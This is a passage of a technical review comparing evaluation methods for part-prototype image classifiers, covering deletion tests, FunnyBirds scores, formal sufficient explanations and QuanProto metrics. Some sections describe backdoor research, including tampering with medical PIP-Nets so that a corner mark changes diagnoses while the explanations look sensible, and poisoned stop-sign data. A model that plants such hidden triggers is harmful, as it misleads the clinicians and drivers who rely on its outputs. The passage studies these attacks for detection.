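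On birds, the random rectangles alone reduced ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, they only reduced the activation change from 28.4% to 28.3%, but adding the penalty reduced it to 1.3%. Too strong a penalty can lower accuracy, and at the highest setting ProtoTree's accuracy on unaltered bird images fell to 72.4%.

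The repair works well for ProtoPNet and TesNet, partly for ProtoTree and hardly at all for ProtoPool. Even the good results need some caution. Sacha and colleagues define misalignment as the largest effect that any change outside the box could have, but a search may miss that effect. A low score could mean that the pixels outside the box no longer matter, or that harmful changes have become harder to find. The repair's training also closely resembles the test, since it uses images altered outside the box.

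Another option is to limit the receptive field itself. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* does this with PixPNet, which traces each cell back to the pixels that can affect it. The aim is a receptive field large enough to contain a recognisable part and small enough to locate it, without a loss of accuracy.

### Deleting and adding pixels

A better picture can also help without any change to the network. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) replaced ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity map with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). PRP assigns a prototype's whole similarity score to the best-matching cell and divides it among the numbers in that cell's vector, giving more to those closest to the prototype's numbers. It then works backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each unit a share according to its contribution, until the whole score is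 spread over the pixels.

In one example, a ProtoPNet had learned to recognise horses partly from a photographer's watermark. The enlarged map highlighted a corner that contained both grass and the watermark, so a viewer couldn't tell which mattered. The PRP map picked out the watermark.

Gautam and colleagues compared the two kinds of map without relying on such pictures, using an addition test. They started with an image of random pixels and gradually copied in pixels from a real photograph, beginning with those the map ranked as most relevant. A good map should make the prototype's score rise quickly. Across 50 photographs of stop signs, the scores rose faster with PRP than with the enlarged maps. Two of the ten stop-sign prototypes turned out to be useless, because they scored highly even on random pixels.

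A deletion test works in the other direction. Xu-Darme and colleagues black out the pixels that a map ranks highest and compute

ratio = similarity after deletion / original similarity

at the cell that originally matched best. They do this for deletions from 0 to 2% of the photograph, in steps of 0.1%, and average the results to approximate the area under the deletion curve. A ratio near 1 means that the deleted pixels hardly mattered, so a low average is good.

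*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the paper, gives the curves for one photograph. Deleting the 0.5% of pixels that PRP ranked highest reduced the similarity to 2% of its original value. With SmoothGrads, which averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the image, the same reduction required deleting 1% of the pixels. Deleting pixels according to the enlarged map had little or no effect.

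The table gives their averages for patches in test photographs, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network.

| Model and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds (cropped) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

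ProtoTree's original maps are barely better than random ones. ProtoPNet's maps are much better than random on birds, and Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest this is because the photographs are cropped, which makes it hard to miss the bird. PRP is not always best, since SmoothGrads did slightly better for a ProtoPNet with VGG19.

The choice of map can change what a user concludes about the model. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted the patches that had less than 5% of their area on the bird. In test photographs, these made up 51.9% of ProtoTree's patches with the original maps and 0.5% with PRP. The original maps would have made the model look badly biased towards background. They can thus suggest a fault that doesn't exist, as well as hide a real one like the watermark.

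Some of ProtoTree's high ratios come from the 2% limit on deletions. When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletions to 10% of the image, the average similarity for ProtoPNet's prototypes fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% was deleted, while the same drop for ProtoTree's prototypes took about 7%. ProtoTree's prototypes therefore draw on an area more than three times as large as the limit, which is about a 32-by-32 patch in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so even a perfect map of that area would score poorly at 2%.

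Nauta and Seifert interpret the falling curves as confirmation that part-prototype explanations are faithful, whereas Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that these networks are not yet inherently self-explanatory. The second conclusion fits the evidence better. Deleting random pixels also lowers similarity, so a falling curve is weak evidence of faithfulness, and the maps that did well are not the ones that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show by default. The tests support using PRP to locate a match, but they don't show that a person would understand the match.

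### Objections to altered images

The most common objection is that a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the similarity may fall because the image is strange rather than because it lacks something the network needs. Xu-Darme and colleagues stop at 2% for this reason. Their results partly answer the objection. Blacking out the places chosen by ProtoTree's enlarged maps leaves 95% of the similarity on birds, so black patches alone do little damage. The objection therefore applies more to the exact ratios than to the ranking of the maps. It is stronger for the addition test, which starts from an image of pure noise.

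Nauta and Seifert add that the shape of a mask can leak information about the class. If someone blacks out exactly the pixels of a long, curved beak, the hole has the same shape as the beak, and a network might still use that shape to identify the species. Masking a rectangle around the beak avoids this but also removes some of the surroundings.

Repeated parts cause a different problem. In Nauta and Seifert's example, a prototype still matches a tyre after one of four disappears. Whether this affects a deletion test depends on where the researcher measures the similarity. Xu-Darme and colleagues measure it at the original cell, so another tyre can't hide the drop. This is the right way to learn which pixels produced a particular match. But the network uses the highest score anywhere in the picture, so its prediction might not change until every tyre is gone.

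Recent work tries to make the altered images more natural. *ConEx* (2026) supplements pixel deletion with tests on FunnyBirds, the set of artificial birds, because pixel deletion takes images too far from the training data. *Keeping Parts Honest* describes a swap test for a classifier that processes each part of an object separately. The test replaces a part with the same part from a photograph of another class, which leaves no hole in the image. The new part pointed to the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The contributions of the other parts hardly changed, as expected under spatial alignment.

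### Car prototypes in a bird classifier

The experiments described so far all leave the trained prototypes in place. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated the prototypes of ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and processes them together. They made ProtoViT classify the birds in CUB with prototypes from photographs of other bird species, and then with prototypes from photographs of cars. The table gives the accuracy for three underlying networks.

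| Underlying network | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the last network, the car prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In one explanation from the DeiT-Small version, a bird is classified as a least auklet mainly because its eye resembles a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The arithmetic behind this explanation is as exact as in any other prototype network. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful to people.

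Baniecki and Biecek also tampered with PIP-Nets that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays, so that a small mark in a corner of the image would change the diagnosis. Depending on the network and the type of manipulation, the mark changed between 75% and 97% of predictions. In some cases the explanation highlighted almost the same patches as before, and in others it offered convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by at most 6.4 percentage points. Looking through the prototypes would not have revealed the manipulation, because the images used to illustrate them contained no marks.

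PIP-Net can abstain when an image contains nothing familiar. When this ability was tested with bird photographs, the skin and bone networks treated about 65% of them as familiar on average, and never abstained.

The manipulations required full access to the model, so they don't show that networks trained in good faith have such prototypes or hidden triggers. But a hospital that obtains a model from someone else can't rule out tampering just because the model is accurate and its explanations look sensible.

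Baniecki and Biecek argue that people overlook such faults because of visual confirmation bias, the tendency to find the resemblance one has been told to expect. Neither they nor the other researchers who altered images or prototypes tested this on people. Hoffmann and colleagues judged for themselves which patches look alike, and Sacha and colleagues assumed that users think the box marks the area the network used. These assumptions are reasonable, but the experiments measure only how the network's scores depend on pixels and prototypes. A 24% drop in activation might not matter to a user who only wants to know which part of the bird matched. A perfectly aligned box around a beak could still mislead someone who thinks the beak's shape matters when the network is responding to its colour.

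## Tests with a known right answer and formal guarantees

Researchers don't know in advance which features a network uses in natural photographs, so they can't say exactly what a correct explanation would show. They can avoid this problem by generating images and choosing which features determine the class. Nauta and Seifert describe a test in which Yeh and colleagues generated pictures of coloured shapes, only a few of which determined the class. Their classifier was almost always right, so they could assume that it used those shapes and check whether its explanations included them.

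### Planted artefacts

A simpler test adds one artificial clue to existing images. Gautam and colleagues, who introduced the PRP maps, added a yellow square to see whether ProtoPNet's prototypes would reveal it. One of their concerns was backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data. For example, an attacker could put post-it notes on stop signs and label photographs of them as speed signs. A self-driving car trained on these photographs might mistake a real stop sign with a note on it for a speed sign.

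Gautam and colleagues found that a user can't repair this kind of fault in ProtoPNet by deleting prototypes, even though at least one prototype should show any artefact the network has learned. The enlarged similarity maps are too coarse to pick out the artefact. Most prototypes also respond to it to some extent, so deleting them all would leave little to recognise the class by. Gautam and colleagues instead used PRP maps to group the training images and filter out those with the artefact. Disabling a bad prototype, which Nauta and Seifert consider a main advantage of these networks, therefore works only if the fault is confined to a few prototypes.

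A planted clue, such as a yellow square, is one feature that a correct explanation should include. The other features it should include remain unknown, so an explanation could show the square and be wrong about everything else.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) controlled the whole image by rendering 50,500 pictures of 50 artificial bird species. All the birds have the same body, and each species is one of the 2,592 possible combinations of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

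A program draws the birds, so researchers can remove a part without leaving a black patch. Hesse and colleagues also removed parts at random from half of the training images and trained the network to assign equal probability to every species that has the remaining parts. The training images therefore include birds with missing parts, which addresses the main objection to deleting pixels from photographs, that the network was not trained on such images.

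To compare different kinds of explanation, they convert each one into an importance value for every part. For ProtoPNet, they draw a box for each prototype of the class, give the box a value equal to the prototype's similarity times its class weight, and add up the values that fall on each part. They then compute three scores from 0 to 1:

- Completeness measures whether the parts marked as important are enough. One check keeps only those parts and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Another removes them and counts how often it changes. A third compares them with the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the species. An explanation that marked the whole bird would do well on all three, so their average makes up only half of the score. The other half measures how well the explanation avoids marking things that don't matter.
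- Correctness measures whether the explanation ranks the parts in the right order. Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn and record how far the score for the species falls. They then compute (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the rank correlation between these falls and the importance values. The same order gives 1, the reverse order gives 0, and unrelated orders average 0.5.
- Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different species, computed on the same image, highlight the parts that belong to each.

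To test contrastivity, suppose the bird in the picture shares its beak and wings with species A, and its feet and tail with species B. The explanation for A should give the beak and wings more importance than the explanation for B does, and the feet and tail less. The contrastivity score is the share of such comparisons that hold, so random importance values would score about 0.5. A tie counts as a failure. Hesse and colleagues use only images where the network itself behaves this way, meaning that the network's output for A falls further when they remove A's parts than when they remove B's, and vice versa.

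ProtoPNet scored 0.75 for completeness, 0.24 for correctness and 0.46 for contrastivity. Its contrastivity is no better than chance, and its correctness is well below chance. A correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, so the parts that mattered most to the network tended to rank low in its explanations. All the other methods that rank parts scored between 0.51 and 0.79 for correctness.

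Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes. Only 51% touched the same kind of part as the prototype's own patch. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five parts, too many for a viewer to tell what matched.

#### From boxes to importance values

The low scores may partly reflect how boxes were converted to importance values. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) used ProtoPNet's similarity maps instead of boxes. This changed the scores significantly, which they argue casts doubt on the original conclusions. Hesse and colleagues had warned that there may be no single correct conversion. The test data can therefore establish which parts the network relies on, but not how a viewer would interpret ten overlapping boxes.

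Removing one part at a time can also give a wrong result about which parts matter to the network. Suppose a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail. If only one is removed, the network still recognises the species, so both parts appear unimportant, although recognition fails when both are removed. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation because most explanations also assign importance to each feature separately.

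### A perfect score on one property and zero on another

*Tell me why* uses FunnyBirds to compare four prototype networks, including its own ProtoFM, which learns prototypes on top of a large pretrained vision network without changing that network. The paper converts explanations into importance values in a similar way to Opłatek and colleagues, and adapts Huang and colleagues' part consistency and stability scores to the exact outlines of the birds' parts. The last column gives the average number of prototypes that contribute to a prediction.

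| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Part consistency | Stability | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 6 |

PIP-Net's prototypes always land on the same part, even when noise is added, but its explanations fail every contrastivity comparison. ProtoViT ranks last on part consistency, where PIP-Net ranks first, but scores well ahead of PIP-Net on contrastivity, so which of the two looks better depends on which property a researcher measures.

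PIP-Net can fail the FunnyBirds test even though Nauta and Seifert call such models contrastive by design. Their argument guarantees only that images with different predictions get different explanations. The FunnyBirds test takes one image and checks whether the importance for each species falls on that species' parts. The prototype scores can differ, as the design guarantees, while the highlighted regions don't show which parts distinguish the species.

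An exact zero should also be interpreted with caution, because even random importance values would get about half of the comparisons right. PIP-Net's explanations probably weren't reversed every time. With only two prototypes, the explanations for two wrong species could easily both give the relevant parts no importance, and each such tie would count as a failure. Hesse and colleagues also enter a zero when a method can't produce the values the test requires. *Tell me why* doesn't report how many comparisons were ties. The zero is therefore better evidence that PIP-Net's explanations leave out the distinguishing parts than that they highlight the wrong ones.

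The completeness checks support the same conclusion. Keeping only the parts marked by PIP-Net's explanations preserved the prediction in 22% of images, and removing those parts changed it in only 21%. PIP-Net still scores 0.61 for completeness because it rarely marks anything irrelevant. ProtoViT scores 0.68 because its explanations mark nearly everything relevant, though they also mark much that is irrelevant.

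*Tell me why* gives ProtoFM an overall score of 0.92 and reports that it outperforms all 24 combinations of models and explanation methods in the original benchmark. But Hesse and colleagues average only completeness, correctness and contrastivity, whereas the figures in *Tell me why* match an average that also includes the model's accuracy and its independence from the background. The best method in the original benchmark, BagNet, which classifies an image from many small patches, beats ProtoFM on both formulas, by 0.90 to 0.88 on the original and by 0.94 to 0.92 with all five scores included. ProtoFM is clearly the best of the four prototype networks.

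Researchers continue to use the benchmark, and *ProtoQuant* also compares prototype networks on FunnyBirds.

### Minimal tests for retrieved examples

Methods that retrieve training examples need different tests, because they don't mark any parts. Nobody can say which training image is the right one to show, but some choices are clearly wrong. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, used this idea to set three minimal tests for similarity measures:

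- Model randomisation: rank the training examples by their similarity to an input, then do it again with random weights in the network. If the ranking hardly changes, the measure doesn't depend on what the network has learned.
- Same class: the most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicts for the input.
- Same hidden subclass: merge several classes before training, for instance cats and trucks into one class and dogs and ships into another. The network never learns the original labels, but the most similar example to a cat should still be a cat and not a truck.

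The best measure was the cosine similarity between gradients. An example's gradient describes how its loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. Two examples are similar by this measure if training on them would push the weights in the same direction.

Distances between raw pixels can't pass the randomisation test, since they don't involve the network's weights at all.

Plain dot products did poorly for a different reason: they favour long vectors. Suppose an input has the vector (1, 0), and two training examples have the vectors (1, 0) and (5, 5). The first example's vector is identical to the input's, but their dot product is only 1, while the second's is 5. The second example would also score highest for an input of (0, 1), so users would see the same training image for very different inputs. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length and correctly ranks the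 first example higher for (1, 0), with a similarity of 1 against 0.71.

The subclass test is the most informative of the three because a measure can pass the class test by finding any example with the right label. But the test also makes the strongest assumption, which is that the network still distinguishes the subclasses. If a network had stopped distinguishing cats from trucks, an accurate measure might retrieve a truck for a cat, and the test would count this as a failure.

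These tests didn't settle which measure to use, and in their 2023 survey, Poché and colleagues found it still unclear whether any approach is better than the rest. One alternative, COLE, computes a saliency map for every example and retrieves the training examples with the most similar maps. Poché and colleagues doubt that COLE necessarily reflects the network's inner workings, because other researchers have questioned whether saliency maps do. They also note that many methods still ignore the model's predictions for the retrieved examples. A user who sees a "similar" case with a different prediction may be confused, a problem the same-class test is meant to catch.

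### Which prototypes are enough to fix the answer?

In a prototype network, the step from similarity scores to classes is simple enough to prove whether the few prototypes shown to a user are enough to determine the prediction. *Tell me why* points out that most published explanations show three or four prototypes, which often contribute less than half of the final score. The paper proposes printing their share of the score, which it calls the Score Explained by Composition (SEC), next to every explanation.

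*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard by requiring an explanation to guarantee the prediction. An Abductive Latent Explanation (ALE) is a set of conditions on the similarities between the image and the prototypes, such that any other image that meets them must get the same class. The full set of similarities always qualifies, so the aim is to find a set from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee.

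Their example has two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. The last two columns give the prototypes' scores for two photographs.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
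| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

An explanation that shows only the top prototype is the same for both photographs, a royal beak with a score of 8. But the network classifies the first as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor. The SEC wouldn't reveal the problem, because the royal beak contributes 80 of the 115 points (70%) for the royal penguin.

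To find a sufficient set for the first photograph, one can start with the top prototype and add the next highest until no other outcome is possible:

1. With only the royal beak shown, every other prototype could score anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the first three prototypes score 8 and the crest scores 0. The emperor would then win by 216 to 120.
2. Adding the emperor neck patch, with its score of 3, means that the remaining prototypes can score at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor now gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and the royal penguin gets 15 + 80 = 95. The royal penguin wins whatever the other scores are.

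Two prototypes are therefore enough. The second is evidence for the wrong species, but including it proves that no other prototype scores higher than 3. An explanation that listed only evidence for the prediction would have left it out.

Soria and colleagues also use the geometry of the latent space to limit the unknown scores, since one known distance narrows the possible range of many others. If an image cell is 1 away from prototype A, and A is 5 away from prototype B, the cell must be between 4 and 6 away from B. These explanations consist of cell-prototype pairs, so their sizes can't be compared directly with a count of prototypes.

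### Completeness against compactness

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of top prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction.

| Dataset | Prototypes in the model | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 9 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12 | 141 |
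| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 100 | 37 | 62 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 68 | 123 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 194 | 526 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 217 | 352 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 1,000 | 868 | 941 |

For a correctly identified bird, a user would have to read about 217 prototype scores on average to be certain of the answer. Soria and colleagues consider the size of these explanations a key finding about prototype networks, not a limitation of their method. They conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages don't justify "nearly all", because a few very large sets can raise an average even if many sets are small. On Stanford Cars, where correct predictions need 12 prototypes on average, ten may often be enough.

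On every dataset where the model made mistakes, wrong predictions needed larger sets than correct ones. On CUB, the geometric method needed an average of 671 pairs for correct predictions and all 98,000 possible pairs for wrong ones. An explanation of that size is far too long to read, and users would get it when the model is wrong, which is when they most need an explanation. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of the set as a warning that a prediction may be unreliable.

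In *Beyond L_2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other designs, including a Gaussian version of ProtoPNet in which each prototype is a probability distribution instead of a point. The table again gives the average number of top prototypes needed.

| Design | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 |
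| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |

The number of prototypes needed depends heavily on the network's design. On CUB, PIP-Net needs 18 and ProtoPNet 314, although their accuracies differ by only about one percentage point. PIP-Net's weights are never negative and are mostly zero, so few prototypes can affect any one class. A second algorithm uses this sparsity by first listing every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class. It reduces PIP-Net's sets to 103 prototypes on flowers and 30 on pets, but is no better on CUB.

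TesNet's set size of 16 on pets is smaller than PIP-Net's, although Soria and colleagues state that PIP-Net has the smallest sets on all three datasets. Sizes also vary widely between images. PIP-Net's average of 18 on CUB has a standard deviation of 38, so some images need far larger sets. ProtoPNet's average over all predictions on CUB was 239 in the first paper and 314 in the second, so retraining the same design can change the result considerably.

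The geometric methods are much slower. On CUB with ProtoPNet, one of them averaged 41 minutes per image, compared with about one second for counting down from the top prototype. The geometric methods didn't finish within the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian design.

Soria and colleagues argue that relative size, the share of all possible items that an explanation uses, is a fairer way to compare designs. It may help researchers study the networks, but it is a poor measure of how much a user has to read. For PIP-Net on flowers, explanations made of pairs of an image cell and a prototype have a relative size of only 0.2% but contain 250 pairs on average.

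In these results, completeness conflicts with compactness. A ProtoPNet explanation is output-complete by design only if it includes all 2,000 scores. An explanation that shows only ten is readable but usually loses the guarantee. The conflict remains even in a sparse model. PIP-Net needs about four prototypes to account for its score for a bird on CUB, according to *Tell me why*, but an average of 18 to guarantee the predicted species. The prototypes that contribute to a score are enough to account for it, but a guarantee must also rule out every other species.

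A guarantee may be more than most users need. It covers every combination of scores that the known ones allow, including combinations that no real photograph would produce. In the penguin example, it has to cover a bird with equally high scores for a royal beak and an emperor beak. A smaller set might determine the answer for nearly all real photographs, so the sizes in the tables are upper limits on what a user would need in practice. Removing or merging duplicate prototypes would also shrink the sets.

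## How the same property name covers different measurements

The sufficient sets of Soria and colleagues give completeness a strict meaning that requires the prototypes shown to determine the prediction. Other researchers use the word for at least three different things, and most of the Co-12 names are similarly ambiguous. Two papers can therefore score the same model on properties with the same name, reach opposite conclusions, and both be correct.

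The table sets the definitions side by side for seven properties. Monke and colleagues apply theirs mainly to sensor signals and prototypes of whole examples, while Schlinge and colleagues apply theirs to photographs and prototypes of parts.

| Property | Monke and colleagues | Schlinge and colleagues | Other definitions | How the measures could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Distance between the prototypes of a model and of its retrained versions | Average share of labelled parts inside the highlighted box (CUB) | Huang and colleagues: share of prototypes that reliably land on one part (CUB) | A prototype always lands on the head but disappears when the network is retrained |
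| Continuity | Distance between an input's nearest prototypes before and after noise | Changes in match location, scores, ranks and class outputs after mild image changes (four datasets) | Huang and colleagues: whether the parts inside the box stay the same after noise (CUB) | Scores barely change, but prototypes with similar scores swap ranks |
| Contrastivity | Distance between prototypes | Distance between prototypes, between their matches in a photograph, and selectivity (four datasets) | Hesse and colleagues: whether explanations for two species stress each one's own parts (FunnyBirds) | Prototypes match different places, none of which distinguishes the species |
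| Completeness | Share of clusters in the training data with a prototype near the centre | Change in a match after noise outside the highlighted box (CUB) | Nauta and Seifert: whether the explanation accounts for the output (by design); Soria and colleagues: whether the prototypes shown guarantee the class (seven datasets) | All the scores together determine the output, but the ten on display do not |
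| Compactness | Number of prototypes | Prototypes in the model, prototypes active per photograph, and two measures of the class weights (four datasets) | Nauta and Seifert: also the number of duplicates | A model has few prototypes but uses most of them for every photograph |
| Covariate complexity | Separation of the prototypes' clusters | Overlap of the highlight with the bird and the background, and part consistency (CUB) | Nauta and Seifert: purity, or whether people can spot a patch that doesn't belong | A tight cluster in the latent space contains both suns and dogs |
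| Confidence | Distance from each data point to its nearest prototype | Not measured | Nauta and Seifert: reliability of the class probabilities, of the explanation, and of the response to unfamiliar images | An input lies close to prototypes of two classes |

ProtoPNet can be complete under one definition and incomplete under another. Its full set of scores is complete in Nauta and Seifert's sense, but a display of ten prototypes will often fail the test of Soria and colleagues. Schlinge and colleagues measure whether the highlights cover all the pixels behind a match, which neither of those results shows. Nauta and Seifert treat tests of the highlighted pixels as tests of correctness, so similar experiments can appear under different properties in different papers.

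Confidence also has more than one meaning. Monke and colleagues argue that confidence in the class and in the explanation are the same when a model assigns the class of the nearest prototype. But if every heartbeat recording in a dataset were at a distance of 0.10 from a normal prototype and 0.11 from an abnormal one, each would get a confidence score of exp(−0.10) = 0.90, even though a tiny change could reverse its diagnosis. Confidence about unfamiliar images is a separate property. Nauta and Seifert point out that ProtoTree still assigns a class to an image in which it finds none of its prototypes, because the image ends up in the leftmost leaf of the tree.

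Researchers who use "consistency" to mean similarity between training runs may still compare different things. Nauta and Seifert describe a test for ProtoTree that compares the latent distances between prototypes from different runs. For ProtoPool, Rymarczyk and colleagues compared how species share prototypes and found negligible differences between runs. This sharing pattern could stay the same even if every prototype represented a different part after retraining.

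### The QuanProto experiments

Schlinge and colleagues made the broadest attempt to turn Nauta and Seifert's recommendations into numbers. Of the 22 measures in their QuanProto library, 13 are new. They used them to compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, PIP-Net and a pruned ProtoPNet, from which they had removed prototypes that seemed to respond to the background. The comparison covers four datasets:

- CUB;
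- Stanford Cars, with 16,185 photographs of 196 car models;
- NICO, with 12,980 photographs of ten kinds of animal, which they split so that the backgrounds in the training and test photographs differ;
- Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), with 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, for which the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes instead of one class.

All the models use ResNet-50 with a 7-by-7 grid, and the results are averages of four runs. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for the final test and chose the training settings on the rest, so that this choice would not inflate the test results. They examined the five highest-scoring prototypes in each photograph, since a user would see only a few, and highlighted the top 5% of pixels in the PRP maps. They measured completeness and covariate complexity only on CUB, because PRP maps take a long time to compute and the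 other datasets lack part labels and outlines.

Several measures are used for more than one property, so the scheme has 28 entries for 22 measures. For example, one measure is the distance in cells between two matches. It should be small when the matches belong to the same prototype before and after noise is added, which tests completeness and continuity, and large when they belong to different prototypes, which tests contrastivity.

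On CUB and Stanford Cars, Schlinge and colleagues' versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool are 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than those in the original papers. Their PIP-Net is about 8 points less accurate, which they attribute mainly to its coarser grid. They wanted to know whether the claimed properties still hold when training is imperfect, so the results are better evidence about that than about each design at its best.

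### Fewer prototypes overall, but more per photograph

On CUB, the two main counts of prototypes rank ProtoPool and PIP-Net in opposite orders:

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Prototypes active per photograph | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 | 0.19 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
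| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0.00 |

ProtoPool has about a quarter as many prototypes to check as PIP-Net across the whole model, but about two and a half times as many for a single prediction. If a paper reports only one of these counts as "compactness", the choice of count determines which model appears more compact.

The order changes again on other datasets. The next table gives the number of prototypes active per photograph.

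| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| NICO | 16 | 3 | 71 |
| AwA2 | 184 | 88 | 70 |

On NICO, PIP-Net has by far the most active prototypes. Its count stays between 68 and 71 on all four datasets, although the number of classes or attributes ranges from 10 to 200. Schlinge and colleagues credit PIP-Net's design with limiting the number of prototypes per photograph. The grid may matter just as much, because the prototypes compete for each of its 49 cells and only a limited number can score highly in one photograph. The original PIP-Net has a 28 by 28 grid (784 cells), so its count could be quite different.

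The definition of "active" also affects the designs differently. A prototype counts as active if its score is more than 10% of the highest score in the photograph. If ProtoPNet's best match has a squared distance of 0.01 and a similarity of 4.61, every prototype with a similarity above 0.46 is active, which allows squared distances of up to 1.7, or 170 times that of the best match. Much of ProtoPNet's count of 1,348 may therefore come from its logarithmic similarity, which falls slowly as distance grows.

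The printed formula also counts active prototypes even if they have no weight in the classification. *Tell me why* counts only the prototypes that contribute to the score, and finds about four for PIP-Net on CUB. Its models differ from those in QuanProto, but the gap between 4 and 68 is large enough that readers need to know which prototypes a paper counted.

Pruning 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes on CUB lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Schlinge and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the removed prototypes still played a significant role in classification. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop is smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 1.3 and 1.8 points.

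### PIP-Net's contrastivity, from near-perfect to zero

Schlinge and colleagues found near-perfect contrast between the places that PIP-Net's prototypes match, whereas ProtoPNet's prototypes tend to match the same places. ProtoPool's prototypes have a similar problem, though they do somewhat better on NICO. But in *Tell me why*, PIP-Net scored zero for contrastivity.

The datasets and trained models differ, but the definitions alone could produce this disagreement. The QuanProto measure gives a high score to a model whose prototypes match different places in one photograph. PIP-Net's design almost guarantees this, because the prototype scores in each cell add up to 1, so at most one can exceed 0.5. The FunnyBirds test in *Tell me why* gives a high score for highlighting the parts that distinguish two species. If one PIP-Net prototype matches the beak and another the feet, the model does well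 on the QuanProto measure but fails the FunnyBirds test when the two species differ only in their tails.

To test continuity, Schlinge and colleagues changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and added noise, slight blur and light JPEG compression, all at once. PIP-Net, whose training encourages continuity, was the most stable overall. The ranks of its prototypes still fluctuated, probably because the top five have nearly equal scores. If two prototypes score 0.98 and 0.97, a change of 0.02 can swap them. PIP-Net could therefore appear unstable if continuity were measured by ranks alone.

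ProtoPNet was more sensitive to these changes on NICO than on birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues suspect that it relies on simpler features when the classes are easy to tell apart. Pruning made the ranks of its prototypes slightly more stable on birds and cars, but not its class predictions. Nauta and Seifert describe another test of continuity, in which ProtoPNet's accuracy fell only slightly when the colours and perspective of photographs were altered. This is weak evidence that its explanations were stable, because the test measured only accuracy.

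The measures of covariate complexity also give conflicting results on whether the models use the bird or the background. ProtoPool does worst on the share of the highlight that falls on the background, but all the models score nearly the same on the difference in average highlight strength between the inside and outside of the bird. The second measure may fail to separate them because it uses only the top 5% of pixels, which all have similar values.

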